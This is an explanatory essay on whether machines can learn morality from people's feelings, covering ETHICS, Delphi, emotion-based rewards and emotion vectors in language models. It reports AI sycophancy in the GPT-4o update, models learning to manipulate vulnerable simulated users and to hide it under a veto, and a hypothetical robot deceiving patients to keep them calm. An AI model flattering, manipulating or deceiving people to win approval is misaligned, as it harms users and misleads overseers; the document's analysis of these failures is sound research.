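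The best model, trained with the same ranking loss, put 81.9% of new pairs in the right order. On a harder set, chosen to contain fewer superficial clues, it got 67.4% right. But reasonable accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee a sensible scale. One of the models scored winning $100,000 at 15.2, winning $101,000 at 14.9 and winning $101,101 at 11.5. It also scored the death of everyone on Earth as less bad than having a severe car accident oneself. Newer models would presumably avoid these particular mistakes.

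A more basic problem with using these scores as a guide to right and wrong is that they measure how pleasant a situation is for one person, usually the narrator. If a porter entertains his friends with a story about a judge's illness, the score reflects how much the porter enjoys the evening and leaves out the judge's feelings. Utilitarians, whose theory inspired this part of the dataset, count everybody's well-being. To follow them, a machine would have to work out who else is affected, score the situation from each person's point of view and add up the results.

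The part of ETHICS on everyday morality collects verdicts instead. Each example describes something the narrator did, and the model has to predict whether people would say that the narrator clearly shouldn't have done it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of sentiment prediction, because the model predicts whether people's reaction would be positive or negative. That description doesn't distinguish feeling bad about something from judging it wrong. A patient may weep at bad news without thinking that the doctor who kindly gave it to her did anything wrong. Because ETHICS contains both verdicts and reported feelings, researchers could compare them.

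### A conscience for a game player

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, made that comparison with 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. The player types a command, reads what happens next, and earns points for solving puzzles. The points are a poor guide to conduct, since 17.2% of the actions that earn them in expert playthroughs are immoral. To measure how badly an artificial player behaves, a group of students spent six months marking the morally significant events in more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code. They gave each event a severity from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3.

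The researchers' program learned to estimate how many points each possible action would eventually bring, and generally preferred actions with high estimates. They then added what they called an artificial conscience. A language model scored each action, and if the score was on the bad side of a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from its estimate, which in effect banned the action:

adjusted estimate = estimated points − 10 (if the conscience flags the action)

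They trained one conscience on the verdicts in ETHICS and another on its comparisons of pleasantness. A third used the students' labels directly, to show what a perfect conscience could achieve. In the table, immorality is the total severity of the wrongs the program did to others in a session of play, averaged over sessions.

| Conscience | Immorality | Immorality from the gravest wrongs only | Share of the available points earned |
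|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | – | 3.68% |
| Trained on pleasantness | 2.44 | 0.040 | 3.96% |
| Trained on verdicts | 1.90 | 0.054 | 3.64% |
| Students' own labels | 0.13 | – | 3.52% |

Verdicts worked better overall, cutting immorality by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables.) This is hardly surprising, since the students' labels were moral judgements too. Pleasantness achieved over half that reduction, which is more surprising because the model had learned only how pleasant things are for the person they happen to. Perhaps people find it unpleasant to imagine doing most of the things they call wrong. Pleasantness did slightly better at preventing the most serious wrongs, but these were so rare in both versions that the difference may not mean much.

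The comparison was reasonably fair. The two parts of ETHICS supplied similar amounts of training data, and the researchers set the thresholds to compare the models on equal terms. But it did not test contextual moral knowledge, because the conscience received only the word "I" followed by the action. The game recorded where the player was and who else was there, but the conscience did not use this information. "I read out the results" would therefore have got the same score on a crowded ward as in a private room.

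### Nearly two million verdicts

Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners, is the best-known attempt to teach a machine morality from verdicts. It was trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper on the project, lists the everyday verdicts from ETHICS among the sources of this data, but not the comparisons of pleasantness.

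Delphi handles some changes of circumstance well. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its answers to new questions matched people's labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from 2023. Part of Delphi's lead probably comes from training on this kind of question, since the older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers added some examples to its instructions.

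Jiang and colleagues also compared two versions of Delphi, one trained on bare acts, such as "speaking", and the other on a mixture that included acts with circumstances attached, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The version trained on the mixture was more accurate (89.7% against 87.1%), even though it had a seventh as many examples. This result challenges the proposal to train machines on feelings. The proposal's main attraction was that feelings respond to circumstances nobody has written a rule for, but Delphi learned to respond to some circumstances from verdicts alone.

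Verdicts have their own weaknesses. Most of the people who supplied Delphi's verdicts were educated white Americans, and Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi has pervasive biases and little awareness of other cultures. They compare their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect people's judgements about many cases and look for the patterns behind them. Rawls later added that principles of justice should sometimes overrule the judgements, and Jiang and colleagues want to correct machines like Delphi in a similar way. Records of feeling would need the same correction. A verdict also leaves out some of what a good record of emotion would contain. A machine can't learn from "It's rude" who was hurt, or whether the people who gave that answer were outraged or mildly irritated.

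### Augmented utilitarianism

Aliman and Kester think feelings are indispensable. Their proposal for combining people's values is based on *augmented utilitarianism*, a framework that changes what a machine's *utility function* takes into account. A utility function gives each option a number for how desirable it is, so that the machine can choose the option with the highest number.

The classical utilitarian version can be written U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world afterwards. Suppose that by evening everyone on the ward knows that a man has hepatitis, either because he told them or because the robot announced it. If the ward ends up in the same state either way, U(s′) is the same. The man's humiliation at the announcement could make the two states different, but he might not have found out about the announcement yet. Aliman and Kester would replace U(s′) with Uₓ(s, a, s′), which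 also depends on the situation beforehand (s), the act (a) and the person judging it (x). With this function, the robot's announcement can score badly even if the man's own decision to tell people does not.

The number that a person gives depends on her state of mind, which they write as mₓ:

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ( mₓ( (s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ ) )

Bₓ stands for the sensations from her body, which she experiences as affect. Pₓ stands for her past experience and Eₓ for her surroundings. The function vₓ converts the resulting state of mind into a number.

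This approach may prevent *perverse instantiation*, in which a machine achieves its goal in a way that nobody wanted. A robot whose only goal was to keep patients calm might sedate them all. A function that measured only how calm the patients were in the final state would score this plan highly. But people who considered the whole plan beforehand would be horrified, and Uₓ would reflect their horror. Sotala's check against people's existing values is a similar safeguard.

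Aliman and Kester's argument for including affect is weaker. They cite neuroscientists who hold that the brain makes no decision without affect, and infer that a utility function that omits it may violate people's moral intuitions. An attacker could then look for cases that the machine scores as acceptable but people find repellent. However, the brain also makes no decision without a blood supply, and that doesn't mean a utility function needs a term for blood flow. A term for affect is useful only if differences in affect change people's verdicts. Some probably do, but Bₓ also covers a visitor's headache. If the headache makes her harsher, the function should give the robot's behaviour a lower score that day, although the robot has done nothing different. The disgust experiments suggest that such effects are usually small.

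The headache is less of a problem if the function is only meant to describe how people judge. In a later chapter, *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) call the framework descriptive and say it should be able to represent whichever moral outlook a society selects. They add that the regular updates are needed because the society's choice could always turn out to be wrong. A machine that followed the function would still need another source of advice on which updates to make.

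### Do feelings add anything to verdicts?

Aliman and Kester left experiments to future work, but researchers could test fairly directly whether affect improves a machine's predictions of moral judgements. They could train one model on verdicts and another on the same verdicts plus people's reported emotions about the situations, then compare how well the two predict verdicts about new situations. A brief literature search found no study that had done this. The experiment with adventure games replaced verdicts with pleasantness, and the paper mentions combining the two only as an interesting possibility.

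The closest available result is discouraging. When Mazeika and colleagues trained their pleasantness model to also predict viewers' 27 emotions, its accuracy on pairs went from 86.7% to 86.4%, and a smaller version's went from 84.4% to 84.9%. The emotion reports could predict pleasantness well by themselves, so the model may have already learned most of the information they contained about it from the comparisons. Something similar could happen with verdicts, in which case emotion reports would be most useful where verdicts are scarce.

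Existing datasets are poorly suited to settling this question. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that most tests of moral reasoning in language models leave emotion out. *E2MoCase* (Greco, Zangari and colleagues, 2024) does label both emotions and moral themes, in about 97,000 paragraphs from Swiss news coverage of 39 contentious legal cases. Anger and disgust tended to appear alongside cheating, betrayal and degradation. They also appeared slightly more often alongside fairness and care, perhaps because an article defending somebody's rights can express as much anger as one describing a crime. This suggests that anger in a text signals a moral issue but is a poor guide to who is in the right. It isn't strong evidence, though, because software assigned both sets of labels, and the correlations may partly reflect words that triggered both programs.

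A convincing experiment would need a third model, trained on extra verdicts that cost as much to collect as the emotion reports. Otherwise, any improvement might only show that more data is better. The experiment should also include cases people disagree about, which most of these datasets left out, and pairs of cases that differ in one circumstance, such as whether the patient agreed to let the ward hear.

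The amber lamps would make a good test case. Someone who had never seen anything like them might feel uneasy on the patients' behalf but still answer "not sure" when asked whether the hospital had done wrong. A model trained only on verdicts would learn very little from that answer. If her unease helped a model predict what she and others would say a month later, after they had worked out what was bothering them, that would be good evidence that feelings can contain moral information before verdicts do.

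## Could a machine learn from people's reactions as it acts?

The models trained on ETHICS and on silent videos learned from answers that researchers had collected in advance. The hospital robot works among people who react to it all day. If it detected that visitors frown whenever it reads out a diagnosis on the ward, it might learn to stop without anyone labeling an example. It might also learn customs specific to that hospital.

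Janhonen (2023), in *Socialisation approach to AI value acquisition*, argues that engineers can't write down everything people value, so they should make machines receptive to approval and disapproval and let them learn how to behave from the people around them. He draws on Haidt's claim that people can change one another's moral judgements without giving reasons.

### A machine that avoids disapproval

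A machine that learns from people's reactions as it acts has to detect disapproval from signs such as tone of voice, posture and facial expression. It also has to give that disapproval some weight when it chooses what to do. Janhonen warns that a machine that can detect disapproval but gives it no weight could be an "artificial psychopath", because understanding how people feel also makes it easier to exploit them.

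He suggests a *social error function*, which would use people's feedback to estimate the difference between what the machine did and what they wanted it to do. He gives no formula, but in a simple version the robot could store a number for how much disapproval it expects from each act, and update it after every reaction:

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (observed disapproval − old expectation)

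Suppose disapproval runs from 0 to 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the robot predicts disapproval of 0.1 for reading out a patient's results on the ward. A visitor's angry look scores 0.9, so the prediction rises to 0.5. The robot scores each option by subtracting predicted disapproval from usefulness, and chooses the highest score. Reading the results on the ward has a usefulness of 0.8. Moving the patient to a private room first has a usefulness of 0.6, because it takes longer, and a predicted disapproval of 0.1. The angry look therefore changes the robot's choice from the ward (0.7 against 0.5) to the private room (0.5 against 0.3).

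The robot can observe disapproval, such as the visitor's angry look, fairly directly. But Janhonen's function also requires the action the visitor would have preferred, and the robot has to guess at that.

Janhonen compares this process to a child's upbringing. Infants smile at an approving voice and respond less happily to a prohibiting one, and children can tell approval from disapproval well before they can identify other emotions. A robot might likewise learn without recognising 27 emotions. But Janhonen also wants it to distinguish disapproval from ordinary disappointment, so it would still need to tell a patient weeping at bad news from one weeping at being overheard. This could be the hardest part, because faces are a poor guide to what people feel, let alone why.

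Parents can also explain what a child did wrong, and they usually care whether she grows up to be decent, as well as whether she pleases them today. Janhonen points out that small children can't do much damage while they learn, whereas some robots could flip a car from the start. He would therefore add fixed prohibitions, such as one against killing people, at least until the machine has learned how to behave.

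### Conforming to whom?

Janhonen thinks conformity is mostly good, because people can't live together without shared norms. He distinguishes it from compliance, which is obeying a norm only under pressure. A robot that merely complied might read out results whenever the ward sister was away. Janhonen wants the machine to have an "internal audience", so that it considers how people would react even when nobody is watching.

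He also describes how conformity can go wrong. In the television programme *Pushed to the Edge*, the mentalist Derren Brown manipulated members of the public into committing what they believed was a murder. Whole societies can approve of things they shouldn't. Some people express disapproval more loudly and more often than others, and a robot that simply added up reactions would give those people more influence.

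Janhonen's main safeguard is that the expected disapproval of wider society should outweigh pressure from one person. If the signals conflict, the machine should reason about the case or refer it to a human. This would help with a bullying visitor, but not in a hospital where staff have always read results aloud and patients no longer mind, because nobody there would send a conflicting signal. Janhonen hopes that machines might eventually reason their way beyond convention, as Kohlberg thought a minority of people do, but he leaves open whether anyone should allow them to.

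### Seventeen faces and a taxi

His article is theoretical, but engineers had already tested whether a machine could learn from onlookers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on its earnings, so they had a reason to care how it drove. Earlier experimenters had asked people to teach the machine with their faces. This team wanted natural reactions, so it told participants only that it was recording their reactions for research.

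Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the recordings with the objects disguised and guessed from people's faces which kind of object was best and which was worst. Five of them did better than chance on average, but only one did so convincingly. The most helpful signs included smiles, pouts, head shakes and eye-rolls.

The team then trained a neural network to predict the taxi's gains and losses from people's facial and head movements. The network received no information about the game, so that it might also work for other tasks. It ranked the three kinds of object better than chance. In a live test, ten new people each watched one session. The taxi kept a probability for every possible ranking, revised these after each reaction, and drove according to the most likely one. It did better than random driving in nine sessions, and in seven the ranking it finally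 rated most likely led to the best possible driving. Cui and colleagues call this test preliminary. The network also had some success with a robot arm that sorted cans for recycling. When the researchers combined reactions from 14 of the original participants, its ranking of eight recordings of the arm had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking.

Nothing moral was at stake in either task. The game also lacked most of the difficulties of a ward, because everyone was paying attention and wanted the same thing, and the consequences of each move were immediately visible.

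### Nervous drivers

Two years earlier, McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, had used a bodily signal. Four people each drove through a simulated maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. When someone is startled or anxious, blood moves away from the fingers and the pulse wave shrinks, sometimes before a crash happens. A neural network learned to predict the size of the pulse wave from the driver's view of the road. The researchers then used its predictions to train a driving program with this reward:

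reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm

The program earned the task reward for things like keeping up speed, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, set how much that reward counted. The program learned from predictions of people's reactions rather than live ones. With a suitable λ, it learned faster and drove for longer before crashing. A λ of 0.25 worked well and also beat a simpler reward for staying away from walls, so the pulse data seem to have reflected more than distance from the walls. If λ was too low, the car hardly moved, because people aren't alarmed by a stationary car.

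A similar problem could make the hospital robot dishonest. Suppose telling a patient that her illness has come back earns the full task reward of 1 but gives her a calm score of 0.4, while keeping quiet earns no task reward and gives her a calm score of 1. Telling her is then worth λ + 0.4(1 − λ) and silence is worth 1 − λ, so the robot stays silent whenever λ is below 0.375. At λ = 0.25, for example, silence is worth 0.75 and telling her is worth 0.55. A driver's fear is usually a sign of real danger, so a car that learns to prevent it will mostly drive better, but the same isn't true of a patient's distress at bad news.

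More recent experiments use brain signals. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 20 people in a driving simulator in which the car ahead sometimes braked without warning. They trained a network to predict the strength of the brain's response from images of the road, and a driving program that treated this response as a penalty became better at avoiding collisions. But the response is associated with surprise, which an act of kindness can also cause, so a strong response doesn't necessarily mean that something bad has happened.

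*Error-related potentials* are closer to disapproval, because they are brain responses to noticing a mistake. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used them to train a simulated robot arm to move a can around obstacles. The reward was higher when the brain recordings suggested that no mistake had occurred, and Kim reports that the arm did about as well as one trained on detailed, hand-written rewards. But the recordings came from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier study, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm's mistakes.

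*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which the arm's success rate rose from 22% to 37% when brain signals had a moderate weight and fell to 14% at the heaviest weight tested. The results varied so widely that even the improvement is uncertain. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) applies the same general idea to language models, using people's mouse and eye movements as they read answers. That method needs new reactions at every round of training, so it would be expensive to use on a large scale.

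All these experiments measured whether people thought a task was going well, or whether they were startled or afraid. None included an act that wronged somebody.

### Reactions the robot never sees

When a robot reads a man's diagnosis aloud on a hospital ward, a visitor frowns and the patient in the next bed looks away. The man may be too drowsy to follow, or may thank the robot out of politeness. His wife would be furious, but she is at work. A nurse might be the best judge of whether the robot has broken confidentiality, but in Europe the robot may not legally infer her emotions from her face.

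People the robot has deceived are more of a problem, because their reactions are positive. If it tells a patient with cancer that his scan is clear, he may smile with relief. By the time he learns the truth, he may be in another hospital and angry with his consultant rather than the robot.

If the robot takes a lack of reaction for approval, it can also unlearn what it has learned. The visitor's angry look raised the robot's expected disapproval on the ward to 0.5. Suppose the robot next makes an announcement there while all the patients are asleep, and records a disapproval of 0. Its expectation falls to 0.25, and it prefers the ward again, by 0.55 to 0.5. It would do better to ignore announcements that nobody noticed, but it can't always tell whether people didn't notice or are merely keeping quiet.

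Even when the robot gets a reaction, it has to work out what caused it, which engineers call the *credit assignment problem*. Suppose the visitor minds either the robot's volume, strangers overhearing, or the robot blocking the television. She frowns 60% of the time when what she minds is happening and 20% of the time otherwise. If the robot starts with no idea which of the three she minds, it can update its probabilities much as Cui and colleagues' taxi did.

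| What the robot does | Does she frown? | It's too loud | Strangers can hear | It's in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reaction | – | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Reads loudly on the ward, in front of the television | Yes | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Reads quietly on the ward, to one side | Yes | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Reads loudly in a private room | No | 11% | 67% | 22% |
| Stops silently in front of the television | No | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |

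The robot could not tell from the first frown which of the three possible causes was responsible, because all three were present. To separate them, it had to read out another diagnosis in front of strangers, which cost a second patient his privacy. The method also works only if somebody has already listed "strangers can hear" as a possible cause. Such a list is harder to write for a ward, where the number of features that might matter isn't fixed, than for the taxi, which had only three kinds of object to rank.

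Timing makes this harder. Cui and colleagues note that people may react late, or early because they see an event coming. A nurse might wince as the robot approaches the bed, and a patient might not feel humiliated until a neighbour mentions his illness at breakfast. People could also fake reactions once they know the robot learns from them. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot trying to get through busy corridors without disrupting anyone. A visitor who wanted it to keep away from her father's bed could scowl at it until it stayed away, even if he needed its help.

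### Learning to please

A machine rewarded for pleasant reactions will learn to produce them, whether or not it acts well. The hospital robot could do this by respecting patients' privacy, but also by telling everybody that their scans are clear, making announcements when patients are asleep, or avoiding the ones who complain. Janhonen recognises that machines might avoid people altogether, solicit praise or silence dissent, and replies that such tactics should conflict with the expectations a machine has internalised. But if the machine learned those expectations from people who were content because they didn't know what it had done, the expectations won't conflict with what it did.

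ChatGPT has already gone wrong in roughly this way, although the reactions were clicks rather than smiles. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

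During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on measures such as correctness and safety, and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so nobody can tell how much of the flattery was due to the new reward.

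The company's checks mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision. Both the misleading reward and the better warning therefore came from people's feelings. Like the experienced nurse with the premature baby, the testers sensed a problem before they could name it.

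OpenAI had already published guidelines saying that its models should not be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

People can also like flattery that makes them behave worse. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers as better, but the people they had quarrelled with had no say in those ratings.

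### Later reactions, other observers and vetoes

One remedy is to ask people later, when they know how things turned out. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and proposes giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, but doesn't test this. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested something similar in 2025. They trained language models to give advice, and evaluators judged the advice only after seeing a simulation of its consequences. These models helped people achieve their goals better than models trained on immediate reactions. Asking later would help with the patient who was wrongly told that his scan was clear, because he will find out, but not with one who never learns that the ward overheard his diagnosis.

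Another option is to collect reactions from people who have nothing to gain from the machine's flattery. Cui and colleagues used onlookers but paid them according to the taxi's earnings, so their experiment doesn't show how well a machine could learn from disinterested people who see a wrong done. Outsiders can also prefer a flattering answer. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing replies to somebody's mistaken belief sometimes chose a well-written reply that agreed with the mistake over a correct one. Observers would also have to know that the scan showed cancer before they could object to the robot's reassurance, and telling them would breach the patient's privacy again.

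The machine could also treat disapproval as a veto. It would pursue its ordinary task but rule out acts that people would condemn. It would get no extra reward for smiles, so it would have no reason to flatter anyone. The artificial conscience in the text adventure games worked this way, with some success, but it learned from stored judgements rather than live reactions. None of the experiments with faces, pulses or brain signals used disapproval as a veto.

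A veto can also teach a machine to hide what it is doing. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. Having a second language model veto harmful conversations during training helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

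On the ward, a veto would also need limits on who can use it and for what. If any sign of distress counted as a veto, the robot could never give a patient bad news. A homophobic visitor could also stop it from helping a gay couple if any visitor's disapproval counted. It may be safer for the robot to respond to disapproval by pausing and calling a nurse, who could find out what the person objects to and whether the objection is reasonable.

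## What have language models already learned from how people write about feelings?

People write about their feelings without any researcher asking them to, in novels, diaries, complaints, letters to advice columns, and messages like the nurse's to her husband about the lamps. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of such text, so these models have already learned from a far larger record of human feelings than any set of ratings or recordings. Although nobody built them for this purpose, they offer a partial test of the proposal to train machines on human emotional responses.

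A language model does most of its learning in *pretraining*, by predicting how texts continue. Suppose a story reads "The robot told the whole ward about his hepatitis, and he". A model that gives "looked away" a higher probability than "yawned" has learned something about humiliation, although nobody labelled the sentence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) that a model needs some grasp of emotion to predict what people will write, since angry customers and satisfied ones send different messages. In a later stage, *post-training*, the developer teaches the model to behave as a helpful assistant.

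Text also has weaknesses as a record of feeling, because people write for readers and characters in fiction often feel what the plot requires. Patients too ill to fill in a questionnaire probably don't write much either.

The test is only partial because the same text is full of moral verdicts, laws, sermons and hospital policies. A model's objection to the robot's announcement may come from stories about embarrassed patients or from a page about confidentiality. Researchers could try to separate the two by removing every verdict from the training text, but they would have to decide whether to remove words like "betrayed", which describe both a feeling and a wrong.

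### Buying a puppy with joy or remorse

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Mohammad Saim and Tianyu Jiang tested whether adding an emotion to a description of a situation changes a model's moral verdict. They took 4,678 situations that divide opinion from an online forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. In one, a person is buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting a dog from a shelter. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, picked one pleasant and one unpleasant emotion for each situation from a list of twelve, and added them with fixed phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Out of anger". The descriptions gave no reason for the emotion. Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

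The researchers also used 1,008 claims from ETHICS about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, a woman can reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she has cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same emotions. The last column of the table shows how often this made the unreasonable claims score higher on average than the reasonable ones.

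| Who rated the situations | Change with a pleasant emotion | Change with an unpleasant emotion | Order of claims reversed (pleasant, unpleasant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18%, 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11%, 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14%, 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3%, 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7%, 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4%, 3% |
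| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3%, 4% |
| Four people (100 situations) | +0.20 | +0.25 | – |

The numbers in the model names give their size in billions of *parameters*, the values that training adjusts. Saim and Jiang conclude that more capable models are less easily swayed. Within the Qwen and Llama families, too, the larger model's ratings moved less. The ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash hardly moved, but their developers have not published the models' sizes, so the reason may be better training rather than size. Models released since then may be even less easily swayed.

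Remorse, though unpleasant, made most models rate an act as more acceptable, and relief, though pleasant, made several rate it as less acceptable. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows that the narrator admits doing wrong, while relief implies that he was worried about something. When they left out these two emotions, the remaining unpleasant emotions lowered the average rating in all seven models and the remaining pleasant ones raised it.

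Unlike with most of the models, unpleasant emotions raised the average rating for three of the four human volunteers, and the researchers call this difference an alignment gap. That is a large conclusion to draw from four people, one of whom responded as most of the models had. All four were more lenient towards remorseful narrators, which suggests that the models learned their treatment of remorse from people. GPT-5.1's ratings shifted no more than the human average, so any gap is mainly a problem for the smaller models.

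The instructions may have exaggerated the effect. Each model received all three versions of a situation together, with instructions to consider how much the added emotions changed the act's acceptability. A model that follows instructions will look for a change. Showing each version in a separate conversation would have been a fairer test.

### When a narrator's feelings are evidence

Saim and Jiang wanted the emotions to be unconnected with the act, like the fart spray in the disgust experiments, but few readers would take them that way. If a nurse writes "Feeling remorse, I read out his results on the ward", we assume she regrets reading them out. If she writes "Out of anger" instead, we take anger to be her motive.

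A narrator's emotion can be morally relevant. It matters whether the nurse read out the results out of compassion, because the patient was frightened and begged to know, or out of spite. If she acted out of fear, somebody may have threatened her. If she is proud of what she did, she may not see what was wrong with it. A model that ignored these emotions would miss information that people reasonably use, so GPT-5.1's steadiness is not obviously a strength. Saim and Jiang also leave open whether it reflects sound judgement or insensitivity.

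The nurse's remorse is a reason to think better of her, but it doesn't undo the disclosure of the patient's secret or make it more acceptable. If anything, it suggests that the act was wrong, since people are more likely to feel remorse about wrong acts. A single rating of "acceptability" doesn't separate the act from the person, so both the models and the volunteers may have been partly rating the person.

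The results for anger are more worrying. Unpleasant emotions lowered the models' ratings of reasonable claims more than their ratings of unreasonable ones, and anger lowered Qwen-3-30B's ratings of reasonable claims by about two points. This may be partly because reasonable claims started with higher ratings and had more room to fall. But suppose the man with hepatitis writes, "Angrily, I deserve an apology because the robot told the ward about my illness." His anger is fitting, but a model with this tendency would rate his claim lower because of it. People who have been wronged are especially likely to be angry, so the bias would often affect those with the best complaints.

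By contrast, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen reported in 2025 that language models judging posts from the same forum overlooked emotional cues that people relied on. The two findings may be compatible, because emotional cues are harder to find in the long story of a full post, whereas Saim and Jiang put theirs right beside the act.

### Paying to punish a stranger

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined the emotions that models report as their own. It used a game in which one player divided 30 points with another, who had to accept. The first player either split the points equally or kept between 16 and 20. An observer could then punish him by reducing his share to nothing, but this took between 0 and 9 of her 10 points. Observers reported how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and how aroused, after seeing the split and again after deciding whether to punish.

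The observers included 1,017 adults in the main study, another 142 in a follow-up, and 4,068 "agents" based on only four language models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). The researchers ran 1,017 copies of each model and gave every copy the profile of one of the human participants. The profile included that person's score on a questionnaire about how much injustice to others upsets them, which may have hinted at what the game was about. The newest of the four models dates from May 2025.

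The models reported more unpleasant feelings about unfair splits than people did, and they punished more often. Among unfair splits, and allowing for cost, unpleasant feeling was more strongly correlated with punishment in three of the four models than in people. The correlation was 0.19 for people, 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for o3-mini.

To find out whether reporting feelings affected decisions, Liu and colleagues had people and models play without reporting them, and both punished less. Reporting had a larger effect on three of the models than on people, and about the same effect on o3-mini as on people. People also punished more after reporting their feelings than after answering a maths question on the same kind of grid, so the extra task alone doesn't explain the effect in people.

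Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotional states to decide. They say their experiment rules out a pattern merely inherited from the training text, but it doesn't seem to. When a model reports strong displeasure, its report presumably becomes part of the text it continues from, and in human writing, outraged observers often go on to punish somebody. A model that had learned only this pattern would behave the same way. The experiment does show that asking a model how it feels can make it harsher, which matters if a hospital plans to have a robot describe its feelings about a nurse's mistake before deciding whether to report her.

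The models were also generally less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing. As the cost rose, people punished less and their feelings influenced them less. GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing was expensive. The two *reasoning models*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, responded to cost more than the other two models but still less than people. In both reasoning models, reported feelings had more influence as the cost rose.

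This is hard to interpret as a moral failing. The human participants received a hundredth of a yuan per point, so punishing someone cost them at most about a penny, but the points were worth nothing to the models. And we might admire an observer who opposed unfairness whatever she had to give up.

The models' lack of proportion is a clearer fault. People punished more often as the split became more unequal. The models tolerated an equal split, punished most splits of 16 to 14, and treated larger inequalities much the same. A player who keeps 16 points has taken one more than an equal share, but the punishment takes away all 16. Contextual moral knowledge includes knowing that murmuring a patient's first name in the corridor is different from shouting his diagnosis, but a robot that supervised a ward the way these models punished might respond to a nurse who did either in the same way.

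### Fear, found in a list of numbers

A model's reports of emotion are text, so they may reveal little about how it reaches a decision. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their employer, Anthropic, released in 2025.

As a language model processes a text, it represents what it has read so far as long lists of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotions. They chose 171 emotion words, including "indignant", "guilty", "contemptuous" and "grateful", none of which were on the list given to the people who watched silent videos. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word itself. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the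 numbers:

fear vector = average for the fear stories − average for the stories about all emotions

A *vector* here is a list of numbers that represents a direction. Suppose there were only two numbers, which averaged 4 and 3 in the fear stories and 1 and 3 in all the stories together. The fear vector would be the difference, (3, 0), because the first number rises when a story involves fear and the second stays the same. A new text that raises the first number therefore scores high for fear. The real lists are far longer, and the researchers also removed patterns that appeared in unemotional conversations.

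To check that the vectors responded to more than emotional words, the researchers wrote messages that differed only in a number. In one, a user says he feels great after taking a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. The vector for "terrified" was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, than when it was 1,000. The difference grew at later stages of processing, after the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. In similar tests, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose increased.

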